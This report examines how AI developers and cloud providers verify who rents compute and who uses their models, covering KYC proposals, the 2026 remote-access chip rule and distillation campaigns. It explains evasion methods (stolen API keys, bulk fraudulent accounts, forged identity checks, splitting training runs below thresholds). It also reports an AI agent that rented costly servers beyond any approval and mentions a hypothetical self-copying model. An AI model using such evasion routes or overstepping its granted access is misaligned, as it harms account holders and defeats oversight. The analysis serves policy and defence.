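# Voluntary checks by AI developers and cloud providers on who rents computing power and who uses their models

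## What is being checked, by whom, and why

AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models. Cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon rent out compute, the processing power on which customers train and run models, and often resell access to other firms' models. Both sell over the internet to customers they may never meet, and some buyers have a reason to hide who they are, for example a company in a country the seller refuses to serve or a thief using someone else's account. Access verification means checking that whoever makes a request is who they claim to be and is allowed to have what they ask for. Much of it is voluntary. Firms set their own rules on whom they serve and how thoroughly they check, though since November 2026 United States law has required some checks on the rental of advanced chips abroad.

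Any one firm sees little of a request, as a made-up example shows. A student types a question into a cheap chat website. The website's owner has no model of its own; it is a reseller, meaning any intermediary, open or covert, that buys model access and passes it on. Its software sends the question to a cloud provider, which passes it to a developer's model, and the answer returns the same way. These exchanges go through an API (application programming interface), the channel through which one program sends requests to another and receives answers. Each request carries an API key, which identifies the customer's account to the cloud provider. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over stolen keys, describes the key used on Microsoft's Azure cloud as a random string of 52 letters and digits.

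The reseller knows the most about the student. It receives her question, her network address and her payment, if she pays, though it may never ask for her real name. The cloud provider knows a good deal about the reseller. Microsoft requires Azure customers to give an accurate name, location and contact details, and every request to its OpenAI service includes an identifier for the customer's resource. Unless Microsoft has approved an exemption, it also keeps prompts and outputs for up to thirty days so that it can look for abuse. None of this necessarily identifies the student. The developer may see less than either company. OpenAI developed the models in the Azure OpenAI Service, but Microsoft holds the customer's account, stores the prompts and employs the people who review suspicious ones. If the reseller had bought directly from the developer, the developer would have one named customer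 and would not know how many people were using its models through that customer.

Contracts deal with this by making the customer responsible for what its end users do. Microsoft's customer agreement does so, and also forbids the customer to rent out or sublicense the service except where the agreement expressly permits it. This works when resellers sign up under their own names. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes proxy services that instead open fraudulent accounts in bulk, both with Anthropic and with cloud platforms that carry its model Claude, and resell the access. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The provider then sees thousands of small, apparently unconnected customers and doesn't know that a reseller is involved.

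### Identity, provenance and authorisation

People often run together three questions about a request: who is asking, where it started, and whether it is permitted.

Checking who a customer is involves two steps, which the *Glossary* in the digital-identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines separately. Identity proofing means collecting and checking evidence that a claimed identity is real, which a firm typically does when it opens the account. Authentication means proving control of something tied to the account, such as a password or a key, each time the customer returns. It shows that someone holds the password or key, but that person may not be the customer.

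Provenance is the person or organisation that originated the request, behind any intermediaries. The closest term in NIST's list is authenticity, which means that data came from its claimed source. Authorisation is the decision to grant access. It depends on whose rules apply, so one firm may refuse a buyer that another serves.

A stolen API key can make someone else's request look like a legitimate customer's. Microsoft alleges that in late July 2024 it discovered somebody using its customers' keys to generate images that its rules prohibit. The keys belonged to real businesses, some of them in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The people behind the scheme had written a program called de3u, which gave users a simple screen for ordering images, and a relay server that passed the orders to Microsoft. Together, the two tools put a stolen key on each request. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime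 network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes creators who built the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, often in paid tiers, and users in several countries. Microsoft has said publicly that the group scraped exposed credentials from public sources, but it concedes in its complaint that it doesn't know exactly how the group obtained all of the keys.

Microsoft had the right company on file and the key was valid, but the person using it had permission from neither Microsoft nor its customer. Filtering content catches only some of this unauthorized use. According to Microsoft, three of the unnamed defendants got in the same way but do not appear to have made anything that broke its terms, so a filter would have had nothing to stop. These are a plaintiff's allegations, but whoever the culprits were, a valid key does not show that the person using it is authorized.

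The same thing happens on a smaller scale. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* reports on a three-person agency that normally paid Amazon's cloud service $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole access keys from one of its rented servers and used them to run Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. The agency was billed $14,000 for a single day, and the charge on the card revealed the theft. Amazon's billing data can lag by up to 24 hours, so a spending alarm may not go off until after the charges have built up.

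Other combinations also occur. A foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company might apply to Anthropic under its own name. Its identity and provenance are then both clear, but Anthropic's rules still bar the sale. An honest reseller gives its true identity, but its many customers remain hidden from the provider.

The usual procedure for the identity question is the know-your-customer (KYC) check, which banks developed. A firm finds out who a client is, who owns it and what it wants the service for before opening the account, and keeps the answers current while the service lasts. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require such checks of firms that rent out very large amounts of compute. A good KYC check may well expose a shell company, but the business in Pennsylvania would have passed. The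 check also doesn't cover a reseller's users unless the reseller checks them too and shares what it learns.

### Why check at all

Developers stress copying more than any other reason for these checks. A model can be copied by distillation, which means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". Distillation is also an ordinary technique. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit through which several large developers share threat information. Its *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that developers distil their own large models into small ones that cost less to run, answer faster or fit on a personal device, and that outsiders may distil an open model if its licence allows it. A developer distilling its own model can also train the student on the teacher's internal activations or on the probabilities that the teacher assigns to possible outputs.

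Adversarial distillation means collecting a model's outputs without permission, usually at scale, to train a competing model. The copier typically has access only to the outputs, and the competing model's quality depends partly on how many the copier can collect. The copier sends the original model carefully chosen prompts, often asking it to write out its reasoning step by step, and trains the competing model on the pairs of prompts and answers. Alternatively, the copier has the original model grade answers and uses the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that score well.

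None of this looks suspicious when requests are viewed one at a time. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that every method it lists also has benign uses. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning, which could be an ordinary business request. Tens of thousands of variations on that prompt from hundreds of coordinated accounts are suspicious. Because the evidence is in the links between accounts, a developer who wants to stop copying has to find out where the requests come from, as Anthropic did before it accused three Chinese developers of such campaigns in February 2026.

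The copying causes an obvious commercial loss, but its total harm is harder to assess. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum also argue that a copied model is likely to keep the original's dangerous abilities and lose its safeguards. This seems plausible, since someone who harvests answers about coding collects few examples of refusal. But neither organization offers a measurement, and Anthropic has a business interest in not being copied.

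Chip rental raises a different worry, which is that it may let companies get around export controls. These laws require a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods to certain countries or buyers, and the United States has applied them to advanced AI chips for China since October 2022. But a company can train a model on chips it doesn't own. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), companies with headquarters in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips in the mid-2020s, yet apparently could rent time on them in data centres elsewhere, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, had earlier advised that supplying computing capacity fell outside the export regulations because the provider sends the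 user no goods, software or technology, as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Egan and Heim saw rental as an opportunity as well as a gap. A provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time, whereas a government cannot recall an exported one. The provider also already knows how much each customer uses, because it bills by the chip-hour. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers partly for this reason and partly because a ban would push those customers towards suppliers that the US government can't monitor. Their argument assumes that the provider knows who the customer is and who owns it.

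AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software themselves, can also rent servers. In a footnote, Egan and Heim imagined a model that spreads like a computer worm and seeks out compute to copy itself, and they wanted providers to make sure that every renter is a legitimate legal entity. InfoQ reports a much less serious case, in which an operator gave an agent full access to an Amazon cloud account and a deadline for scanning a hobbyists' network. The agent rented five large machines with 48 virtual processors each, then repeated the order several times. The hobbyists estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough. The operator noticed a day later, when the card was charged $6,531.30. Amazon eventually settled for $1,894.

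The account in this case was genuine, the operator had handed over the credentials, and a KYC check would have found a real person, but nobody had approved the purchase. Although one expensive mishap is weak evidence about self-copying models, it shows a gap in the usual terminology, because in NIST's guidelines the subject whose identity a firm checks is always a natural person.

### Own rules, agreements and legal duties

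It would be easy to take all these practices for a common industry standard. Most are the policy of one firm.

| Practice | Status | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| No commercial access to Claude in China, or for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad | Anthropic's own rule | Anthropic and its customers |
| Stricter verification of educational, security-research and start-up accounts | Anthropic's own rule | Applicants for those accounts |
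| True contact details; no resale without permission | Microsoft's own contract terms | Azure customers |
| Measures to detect fraudulent users of customers' own applications | Microsoft's own code of conduct | Customers of its generative AI services |
| Exchange of threat information | Agreement among firms | Participating members of the Frontier Model Forum |
| KYC checks by providers of very large amounts of compute | Proposal by Egan and Heim | Nobody, as a proposal |
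| Licences and customer checks for large-scale chip rental through overseas data centres | Legal duty | Chip suppliers and data-centre operators |

A firm can change its own rule whenever it likes, and the rule does not bind its competitors. No law made the firm write the rule, though it may still have legal force against customers who signed a contract. In an agreement among firms, each has promised something to the others, and the agreement's effect depends on exactly what they promised. Firms that agree to exchange information about abuse have not promised to vet customers in the same way or to turn away the same ones. In its distillation brief, the Frontier Model Forum hopes for "shared norms around responsible model use" but prescribes no customer check. Anthropic's statement that it passes technical indicators to other developers, cloud providers and authorities describes only its own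 conduct.

In 2023 Egan and Heim wrote that no US cloud provider had any obligation to verify its customers before giving them advanced compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, changed the position for overseas data centres. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The bureau said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule is meant to stop buyers from getting round the chip controls through third countries.

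The rule covers access through an intermediary, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out. Exporters must obtain records of the data centre's own KYC checks, including who owns its customers. If the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, the exporter must resolve the doubt before going ahead. The rule does not tell developers to verify everyone with an API key, but they can't ignore it. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) interprets it as requiring a licence when remote access is used to train or supply models for the restricted companies.

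This duty is not quite settled. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and that data centres already serving such companies above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had earlier backed a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it believed it lacked that power. The bureau now says that renting these chips to Chinese companies through third countries has been unlawful since 2023, which will surprise firms that relied on its earlier advice.

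## Checking who rents computing power

Under the November 2026 rule, an exporter needs records of a foreign data centre's customer checks, so the data centre must first check its customers. In 2023, Egan and Heim described how a compute provider might do this, borrowing most of the steps from banking. They envisaged the checks as a legal duty, but a provider could adopt most of the procedure voluntarily. It would then have to decide for itself which customers count as high-risk.

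### The procedure

A provider first decides which customers to check, since a small rental, such as a student using one chip for an afternoon, doesn't warrant investigation. Egan and Heim proposed a threshold based on the total number of arithmetic operations that a customer's chips perform. A provider can work out this total from its bills and the speed of each type of chip, without seeing the customer's code or data. They suggested starting at roughly the number of operations used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, which had cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have reached that threshold at the time. Egan and Heim also wanted the government to review it regularly, because better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations.

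The threshold deliberately leaves out some dangerous work. Specialised models that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons already exist and need far less compute than the threshold. Egan and Heim left these to other safeguards because a threshold low enough to catch them would overwhelm the government with information about harmless customers.

A more practical difficulty is that nobody knows how much computing power a customer will use in total until the customer has used it. Egan and Heim therefore propose that the provider set warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off any customer who reaches it without having passed the checks. Trial runs also count towards the total. Developing a model can take two to four times as many operations as the training run itself, so a customer might reach the threshold while building a model whose training run is well below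 it.

Next the provider identifies the customer. The customer company supplies its name, proof of incorporation, tax number and lists of directors and board members. For key staff and every beneficial owner, it also gives a date of birth, nationality, home address and the number of a government identity document. Egan and Heim take their definition of a beneficial owner from US financial regulation: anyone who has substantial control over the company or holds at least 25 percent of it. If five investors each hold 20 percent, none of them meets the ownership threshold, so each counts as a beneficial owner only if they have substantial control.

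The provider compares these answers with government registries. It also asks in general terms what the computing is for and, where relevant, who will be subletting it. A new federal requirement for companies to report their beneficial owners was due to start in January 2024, and Egan and Heim expected it to make the people behind shell companies easier to identify. In March 2025 the Treasury dropped the requirement for companies formed in the United States, so providers depend more on what customers choose to disclose.

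Once it has the names, the provider searches government lists. The main ones are the Entity List, which names organisations that exporters may not supply with controlled goods without a licence, and the Treasury's list of people and companies under sanctions. Egan and Heim add some looser signs of risk: an owner based in a country of concern, a director currently affiliated with a research institution there, network addresses or heavy data traffic from that country, money of unclear origin, or an order much larger than leading models normally need. They treat these mostly as reasons to report a customer to the government. Automatic refusal would be hard to defend, because many harmless academics must be affiliated with research institutions in those countries.

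The provider keeps checking after the customer gets access. It looks for a contract that grows beyond what the customer's described project would need, or for a customer who claimed to be running a finished model but whose machines appear to be training a new one. If it finds a problem, it reports the customer, refuses further access, or both, and records the decision. Under the 2023 proposal, a company on the Entity List would need a licence to rent compute above the threshold. For other Chinese customers, Egan and Heim wanted the government to use the reports to learn where the risks were before imposing narrower restrictions.

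### What a provider can see

Egan and Heim later made a broader proposal with six other researchers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives compute providers four roles. As securers, they protect customers' models and data from theft. As record keepers, they store information about who used how much compute. As verifiers, they check customers' identities and certain facts about what customers are doing. As enforcers, they limit or cut off customers who break the rules. The paper compares providers to airlines, which must keep records on passengers, check who they are, and deny boarding for specified violations.

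This goes beyond a know-your-customer (KYC) check in two ways. Security protects the customer as well as the public, so a provider has a commercial reason to offer it. The proposal also covers AI companies that run their own data centres, where an identity check would be pointless because the customer and the provider are the same firm. Heim and colleagues don't want such a company to avoid oversight by calling its use internal. They exclude services that only sell access to a ready-made model.

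The usefulness of these checks depends heavily on how much a provider can verify without looking at the customer's work. A provider usually knows how much compute a customer uses, how many chips the customer ordered and how they are connected. This helps it distinguish training from inference, which means running a finished model for users. Chips that train one large model need fast links because they must constantly combine their results, while separate copies of a finished model can answer different users with little communication between them. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably develop reliable ways to recognise a large training run from such data, but they say that making these methods robust against customers who disguise their work is an unsolved problem.

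Billing data can't show what a model is trained on, what it is for, or whether its developer tested it for dangerous abilities. A model for designing medicines and a model for designing poisons could produce identical bills. The provider can ask what a model is for, but Egan and Heim concede that it would struggle to confirm the answer. Some providers also sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data. Heim and colleagues hope that a version of this technology will eventually let customers prove particular facts about a training run while keeping the rest secret, but they say it still needs research.

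A provider can therefore measure fairly well how much computing power a customer uses, but can tell almost nothing about what the customer intends to do with it. This is why both proposals start from a threshold, and why customers with something to hide would try to stay below it.

### Splitting a training run

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs to the government once they reached 10^26 operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in practice, a run of that size takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. To finish in ninety days, the developer would need some 32,000 chips running day and night. Large customers negotiate their prices privately, but at an assumed $3 per chip-hour the run would cost a little over $200 million.

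No provider would overlook an order of that size. But if the developer splits it equally among ten providers, using a different company name with each, each provider rents out about 3,200 chips and earns about $20 million. Each sees only a tenth of the threshold, well below the 50% that triggers the first warning. Even splitting the order among three providers would avoid every warning, because each would see only a third of the threshold. Each provider could check its customer carefully and still find a solvent company with a plausible project.

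Egan and Heim expected AI developers to try to stay under the reporting threshold by dividing a large project into smaller ones, as some bank customers do with cash deposits. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and splitting deposits to avoid such a report, known as "structuring", is now a crime under US law.

They nevertheless thought a threshold would work because of how people buy compute. Developers prefer a single large cluster with fast connections to scattered groups of chips. Chips were also scarce, so anyone who wanted thousands had to ask in advance, and orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually went through a sales team. Above all, Egan and Heim expected most customers to use far less compute than the threshold and a few to use far more, with hardly anyone in between. A provider could then examine the heavy users thoroughly and leave the rest alone.

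The argument about connections is persuasive for a single continuous run, which would probably be much slower if split across ten companies' buildings. It is weaker for the rest of a developer's work, because testing variants of a design, generating training data and training several small models are separate jobs that the developer can easily give to different providers.

The claim about two groups of customers has probably held up less well. Egan and Heim cited estimates that the compute used in training doubled every six to twelve months. At those rates, it grows 8- to 64-fold in three years, so a threshold that covered a handful of models in 2023 would cover many more by 2026. The government could raise the threshold to keep the group small, but then larger projects would fall below it.

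The sales teams are a better safeguard than they first appear. Even after the split, each of the ten orders is worth about $20 million, so somebody at each provider will have negotiated with the customer. But these people don't know about the other nine customers. Egan and Heim wanted providers to share information for this reason, though they recognised that competition law might restrict it.

The November 2026 rule instead measures how much computing capacity a customer can use at once. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a standard measure of chips' peak capability. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing a calculation by TechCrunch, puts this at about 750 H100 chips. A developer would need more than forty unconnected data centres to finish the run in ninety days while staying below the limit at each one.

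This makes splitting much harder but not impossible. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, which share resources and balance work over a network. The firm expects the method of adding up linked centres to be a main subject of industry comments. The low limit is tolerable because it applies only to companies from China and the other restricted countries. To identify these customers, though, a data centre has to check the ownership of many others.

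### The US rules so far

The US government has tried several times to make cloud providers identify their customers. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to require this, aiming to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers. Egan and Heim suggested building on that order, with light checks for all accounts and thorough ones for the largest AI customers. Executive Order 14110 later addressed AI explicitly. Heim and colleagues write that it called for providers to identify foreign customers and tell the government when one of them trained a highly capable model. They wanted to extend this to domestic customers, who could also build something dangerous.

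In January 2024 the department proposed regulations to carry out both orders. Providers, and foreign companies that resold their services, would have had to identify their foreign customers and those customers' owners. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 but not his own 2021 order, so the proposal kept part of its legal basis. The department does not appear to have issued final regulations by the end of 2026, and proposed regulations are not legally binding.

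The Bureau of Industry and Security took a softer approach in May 2025 by publishing guidance on warning signs that a buyer might be diverting advanced chips. Such guidance describes what the bureau expects of a careful seller, but it does not require cloud providers to identify their customers. According to National Law Review, the bureau also said that year that it would not enforce AI model restrictions that would have limited Chinese companies' ability to rent chips.

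Some legal risk remained even then. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) points out that giving someone remote access to controlled technology, rather than just computing power, could already count as an export. American citizens and companies might also need a licence to support certain activities abroad.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the bureau had earlier backed, would give the bureau clear authority over ordinary chip rental. An earlier version, introduced in September 2024, stalled in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the current version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines "remote access" as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from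 a location other than the item's, and it covers negligent as well as deliberate access.

The bill would not itself create a customer check. Freshfields notes that it names no countries, chips or licence requirements and leaves these to the bureau. Its supporters disagree about how far the authority should reach. The AI policy think tank IAPS favours the bill in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, but argues that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

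That version went to the Senate Banking Committee and had not become law by early December 2026. By then, some of its purpose had moved into another bill, the AI Overwatch Act. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. The act includes provisions, backed by one of the Remote Access Security Act's Senate sponsors, to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres. The defence bill still had to pass, although Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

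Meanwhile the bureau went ahead with its November rule, although some lawyers doubt it had the authority. The rule gives data centres a strong reason to keep good records. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if a data centre withholds information about its customers, the law presumes that the chip supplier knows of a forbidden use. The supplier then needs a licence, so a data centre that refuses to answer may not get its chips.

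A data centre sometimes needs to know what its customer is doing with the chips, as well as who the owner is. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, but a data centre must know how the chips are being used to rely on the exemption. Billing records are poor evidence of that.

A general requirement for providers renting out chips inside the United States to identify their customers was still only a proposal, made in January 2024.

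### Objections, and checks nobody requires

Not all cloud companies have opposed such duties. Microsoft called for KYC checks on advanced AI in its 2023 report on regulation, and Egan and Heim counted on Microsoft's support to win over other firms and governments. But the bureau abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration, amid protests from industry and allied governments, according to Morrison Foerster.

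The best figure for critics of KYC's cost comes from banking. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion complying with financial-crime rules in 2022. Egan and Heim expected checks on compute to cost far less, because only a few customers of a few wealthy providers would exceed their threshold. This is reasonable for a threshold set at the scale of GPT-4, but one of about 750 chips also covers smaller data centres, which have fewer staff to investigate who owns their customers.

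Privacy may be the more serious objection for providers, because it is part of what they sell. Egan and Heim predicted that industry would react strongly to any rule that made providers inspect customers' work, and compared the likely reaction to Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI. Their scheme avoids such inspection by using only billing and ordering data, but this data reveals little about what customers use the computing power for.

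Customers who dislike the checks can also go to a foreign provider. Egan and Heim acknowledged that the United States could lose business this way if it acted alone, and recommended persuading European countries and Japan to adopt similar rules. Heim and colleagues added that foreign governments might hesitate to buy from American providers that report on their customers. Both are predictions, and the size of the loss would depend on how good the foreign alternatives were.

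Providers already do some checking without any legal duty. Egan and Heim supposed that providers do something like KYC on large orders to make sure they will be paid, and that they look for single customers posing as several to get round the terms of service. These practices would help anyone setting up a fuller procedure. But a provider worried about payment checks whether the customer has money, so it could miss the hidden owner of a well-funded company.

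Cloud providers may well neglect voluntary checks on who rents computing power, since US banks neglected even a legal duty to report large transactions. Banks had this duty from the early 1970s, but regulators did not enforce it and compliance stayed low. Reporting rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

Chip suppliers can impose conditions of their own, and Nvidia reportedly limits whom some of its partners may serve. In December 2026 it announced that "neoclouds" (smaller cloud companies specialising in AI chips) outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are so that the US government can audit them. Eastland notes that Nvidia and other companies had previously called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible, and that Congress was about to require something like it anyway.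 The tracking should help to catch smugglers, but it would not help against a customer who rents remotely through a shell company, because the chips would be where Nvidia expected them to be.

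## Checking who uses a model

A company that rents out chips by the thousand negotiates with its biggest customers, but a company that sells access to a model may have millions of small customers its sales staff never talk to, such as people who pay $20 a month for a chatbot. Software therefore does most of the checking when an account opens. Developers save closer vetting for customers who want the riskiest features. They also watch how people use their accounts afterwards, because some customers who pass the first check should have failed it.

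### Opening an account

At sign-up, a developer can text a code to a phone number, ask for a payment card, look up the country of the user's IP address, and require an identity document with a live face scan. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) lists checks like these among the obstacles facing people in China who want to buy American models. Phone numbers and cards are weak evidence of identity, since people can borrow or buy both. The document and face scan tie the account to a particular person, but the developer still doesn't learn who that person works for.

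In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify their identity before using some of its most advanced models through the API. Someone had to present a government identity document from a country that OpenAI serves, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. This makes bulk registration harder, but unlike a full KYC check, it doesn't establish who owns the organisation.

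Anthropic attributes its ban on use in China to "legal, regulatory, and security risks" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). A company can get around a country ban by signing up through a subsidiary abroad. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its rule to refuse any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a country it doesn't serve, wherever the customer operates. Anthropic argued that the law in such countries can compel companies to hand over data or cooperate with intelligence services.

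Ownership is much harder to check than location. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Japan. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company only 36% of the software firm, but it controls the holding company and therefore the firm. Anthropic would need ownership records from two countries to discover this, and would have to decide that control matters more than the multiplied share. It can do that work for a large corporate contract. For a customer who spends $50 a month, a developer will probably have to accept whatever the customer declares.

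Some accounts deserve extra care because developers offer them on generous terms, which attract people who can pose as many eligible customers, such as students. Anthropic chose educational, security-research and start-up accounts for its stricter checks because fraudsters exploited them most. Uren reports that covert resellers also collect the free credits that come with new accounts.

Stricter checks have a limited effect as long as customers can pay someone else to pass them. Drawing on a profile of the Chinese grey market, Uren describes businesses that supply accounts, phone numbers and payment, and that forge documents or recruit real people abroad when a developer asks to see the user's face. Each additional check should raise the price of an account. So far the price seems low, because Chinese customers pay as much as 70% to 90% less than the official rate for Claude. Resellers fund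 part of this discount by sharing one subscription among several users, selling users' conversations, or secretly substituting a cheaper model, so the discount doesn't show exactly how much the checks add to resellers' costs. Still, resellers could hardly charge so little if the checks were very expensive to defeat.

### Vetting for the riskiest features

Under a trusted-access programme, a developer gives vetted users abilities that it withholds from everyone else. Anthropic has done this with an entire model. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026) reports that only participants in Anthropic's Project Glasswing could use Mythos, the company's most advanced model for cybersecurity, and that Anthropic created another model, Fable, to give the public some of the same abilities. Anthropic has since announced it is extending Glasswing to about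 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

OpenAI has instead relaxed the restrictions for approved users on a model that the public already uses. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced a programme for life scientists, in which approved institutions would get detailed answers that could have both medical and harmful uses. The model would still refuse to help make weapons. OpenAI said it would consider each applicant's biosafety and security controls and its intended work. In February 2026 it started a similar programme for cybersecurity, in which individuals could verify their identity and companies could apply for whole teams.

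These programmes work best when they are small. If 150 organisations apply, staff can telephone each one, confirm that the applicant works there and ask what the team intends to do, which would be impossible for ten million accounts. But checking applicants through their employers can exclude independent security researchers, who may need the same tools as a bank's security department but have no institution to vouch for them. The developer could accept a researcher's passport instead, but this would only establish her name, and the developer would still have to judge her intentions.

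There is modest evidence that these restrictions help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of the cases, a distillation campaign, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. But Anthropic selected the most notable cases it had detected, and it hadn't offered these models for the whole period. Anthropic also credits Fable and Mythos's safeguards against harmful cyber work, so vetting users may explain only part of the result.

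### Who holds the data

A developer can compare a customer's name, payment card and behaviour only if it has all three. Often another company in the supply chain has some of this information instead.

| How the user gets access | Who can identify the user | Who holds payment data | Who holds usage data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from the developer | Developer | Developer and its payment processor | Developer |
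| Through a cloud provider | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Mainly the cloud provider; the developer gets what their contract allows |
| Through an open reseller | Reseller, if it asks | Reseller; the supplier sees only the reseller's payments | Reseller sees each user; the supplier sees all the users' requests under the reseller's account |
| Through a covert reseller | Reseller, if it asks | Reseller; the supplier sees the cards behind the false accounts | Reseller sees each user; the supplier sees requests spread over apparently unrelated accounts |

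A developer learns the most about its users when it sells access directly, although some corporate customers negotiate terms that stop it from keeping their prompts. When a cloud service hosts the model, the developer needs the provider's help to check users, and its own defences may be weaker. After a copying campaign in July 2026, OpenAI worked with other providers to disrupt accounts that had moved through their services. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI's next step was to extend the protections on its own tools to the versions of its models that partners host.

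A company trying to copy a model can exploit these differences. In a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI describe companies that spread requests over developers' own APIs, cloud providers and aggregators, which are services that offer many developers' models through one account. When one route closes, the requests automatically move to another. Some aggregators also remove data about the user before passing a request on. Honest customers might want this for privacy, but it leaves the developer with less to check.

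A reseller may itself be the company the developer wants to keep out. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, Anthropic alleges that the Chinese developer MiniMax used an undisclosed shell company to run a reselling service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. If so, asking the reseller to identify its users would have been pointless.

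Anthropic also alleges that another Chinese company, SenseTime, bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors. A buyer of transcripts doesn't need an account, so checks at sign-up can't stop the purchase. Martindale (2026) suggests in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but that buying other people's conversations remains a problem.

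### The evidence on copying

Most of the evidence that Chinese developers copy American models comes from the US government or from the companies whose models they are said to copy. Anthropic gave the first detailed figures in February 2026, when it attributed more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three companies. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

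Anthropic explained in outline how it identified them. Data attached to some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and Anthropic used other data to identify particular researchers at DeepSeek. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running and compared the campaign's timing with the company's published product plans. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. These claims are specific, and some would be hard to explain innocently. But Anthropic published no records that an outsider could check, and it used the same announcement to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported.

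Other companies made similar complaints that month. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes a memo in which OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and had hidden the source of their requests by sending them through other companies' services. Google reported attempts against its Gemini models. Because three competitors reported similar activity, Anthropic probably did not misread its own data, although all three would benefit from action against Chinese rivals.

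Anthropic's later figures are much larger. In June it told US lawmakers that people affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In September it attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, from just over 3,500 accounts, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The second count covers a longer period that overlaps the first, yet it includes far fewer accounts. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that the 3,500 accounts all used a single fixed prompt, so Anthropic may have counted only that group. Because the periods overlap, the two totals should not be added together.

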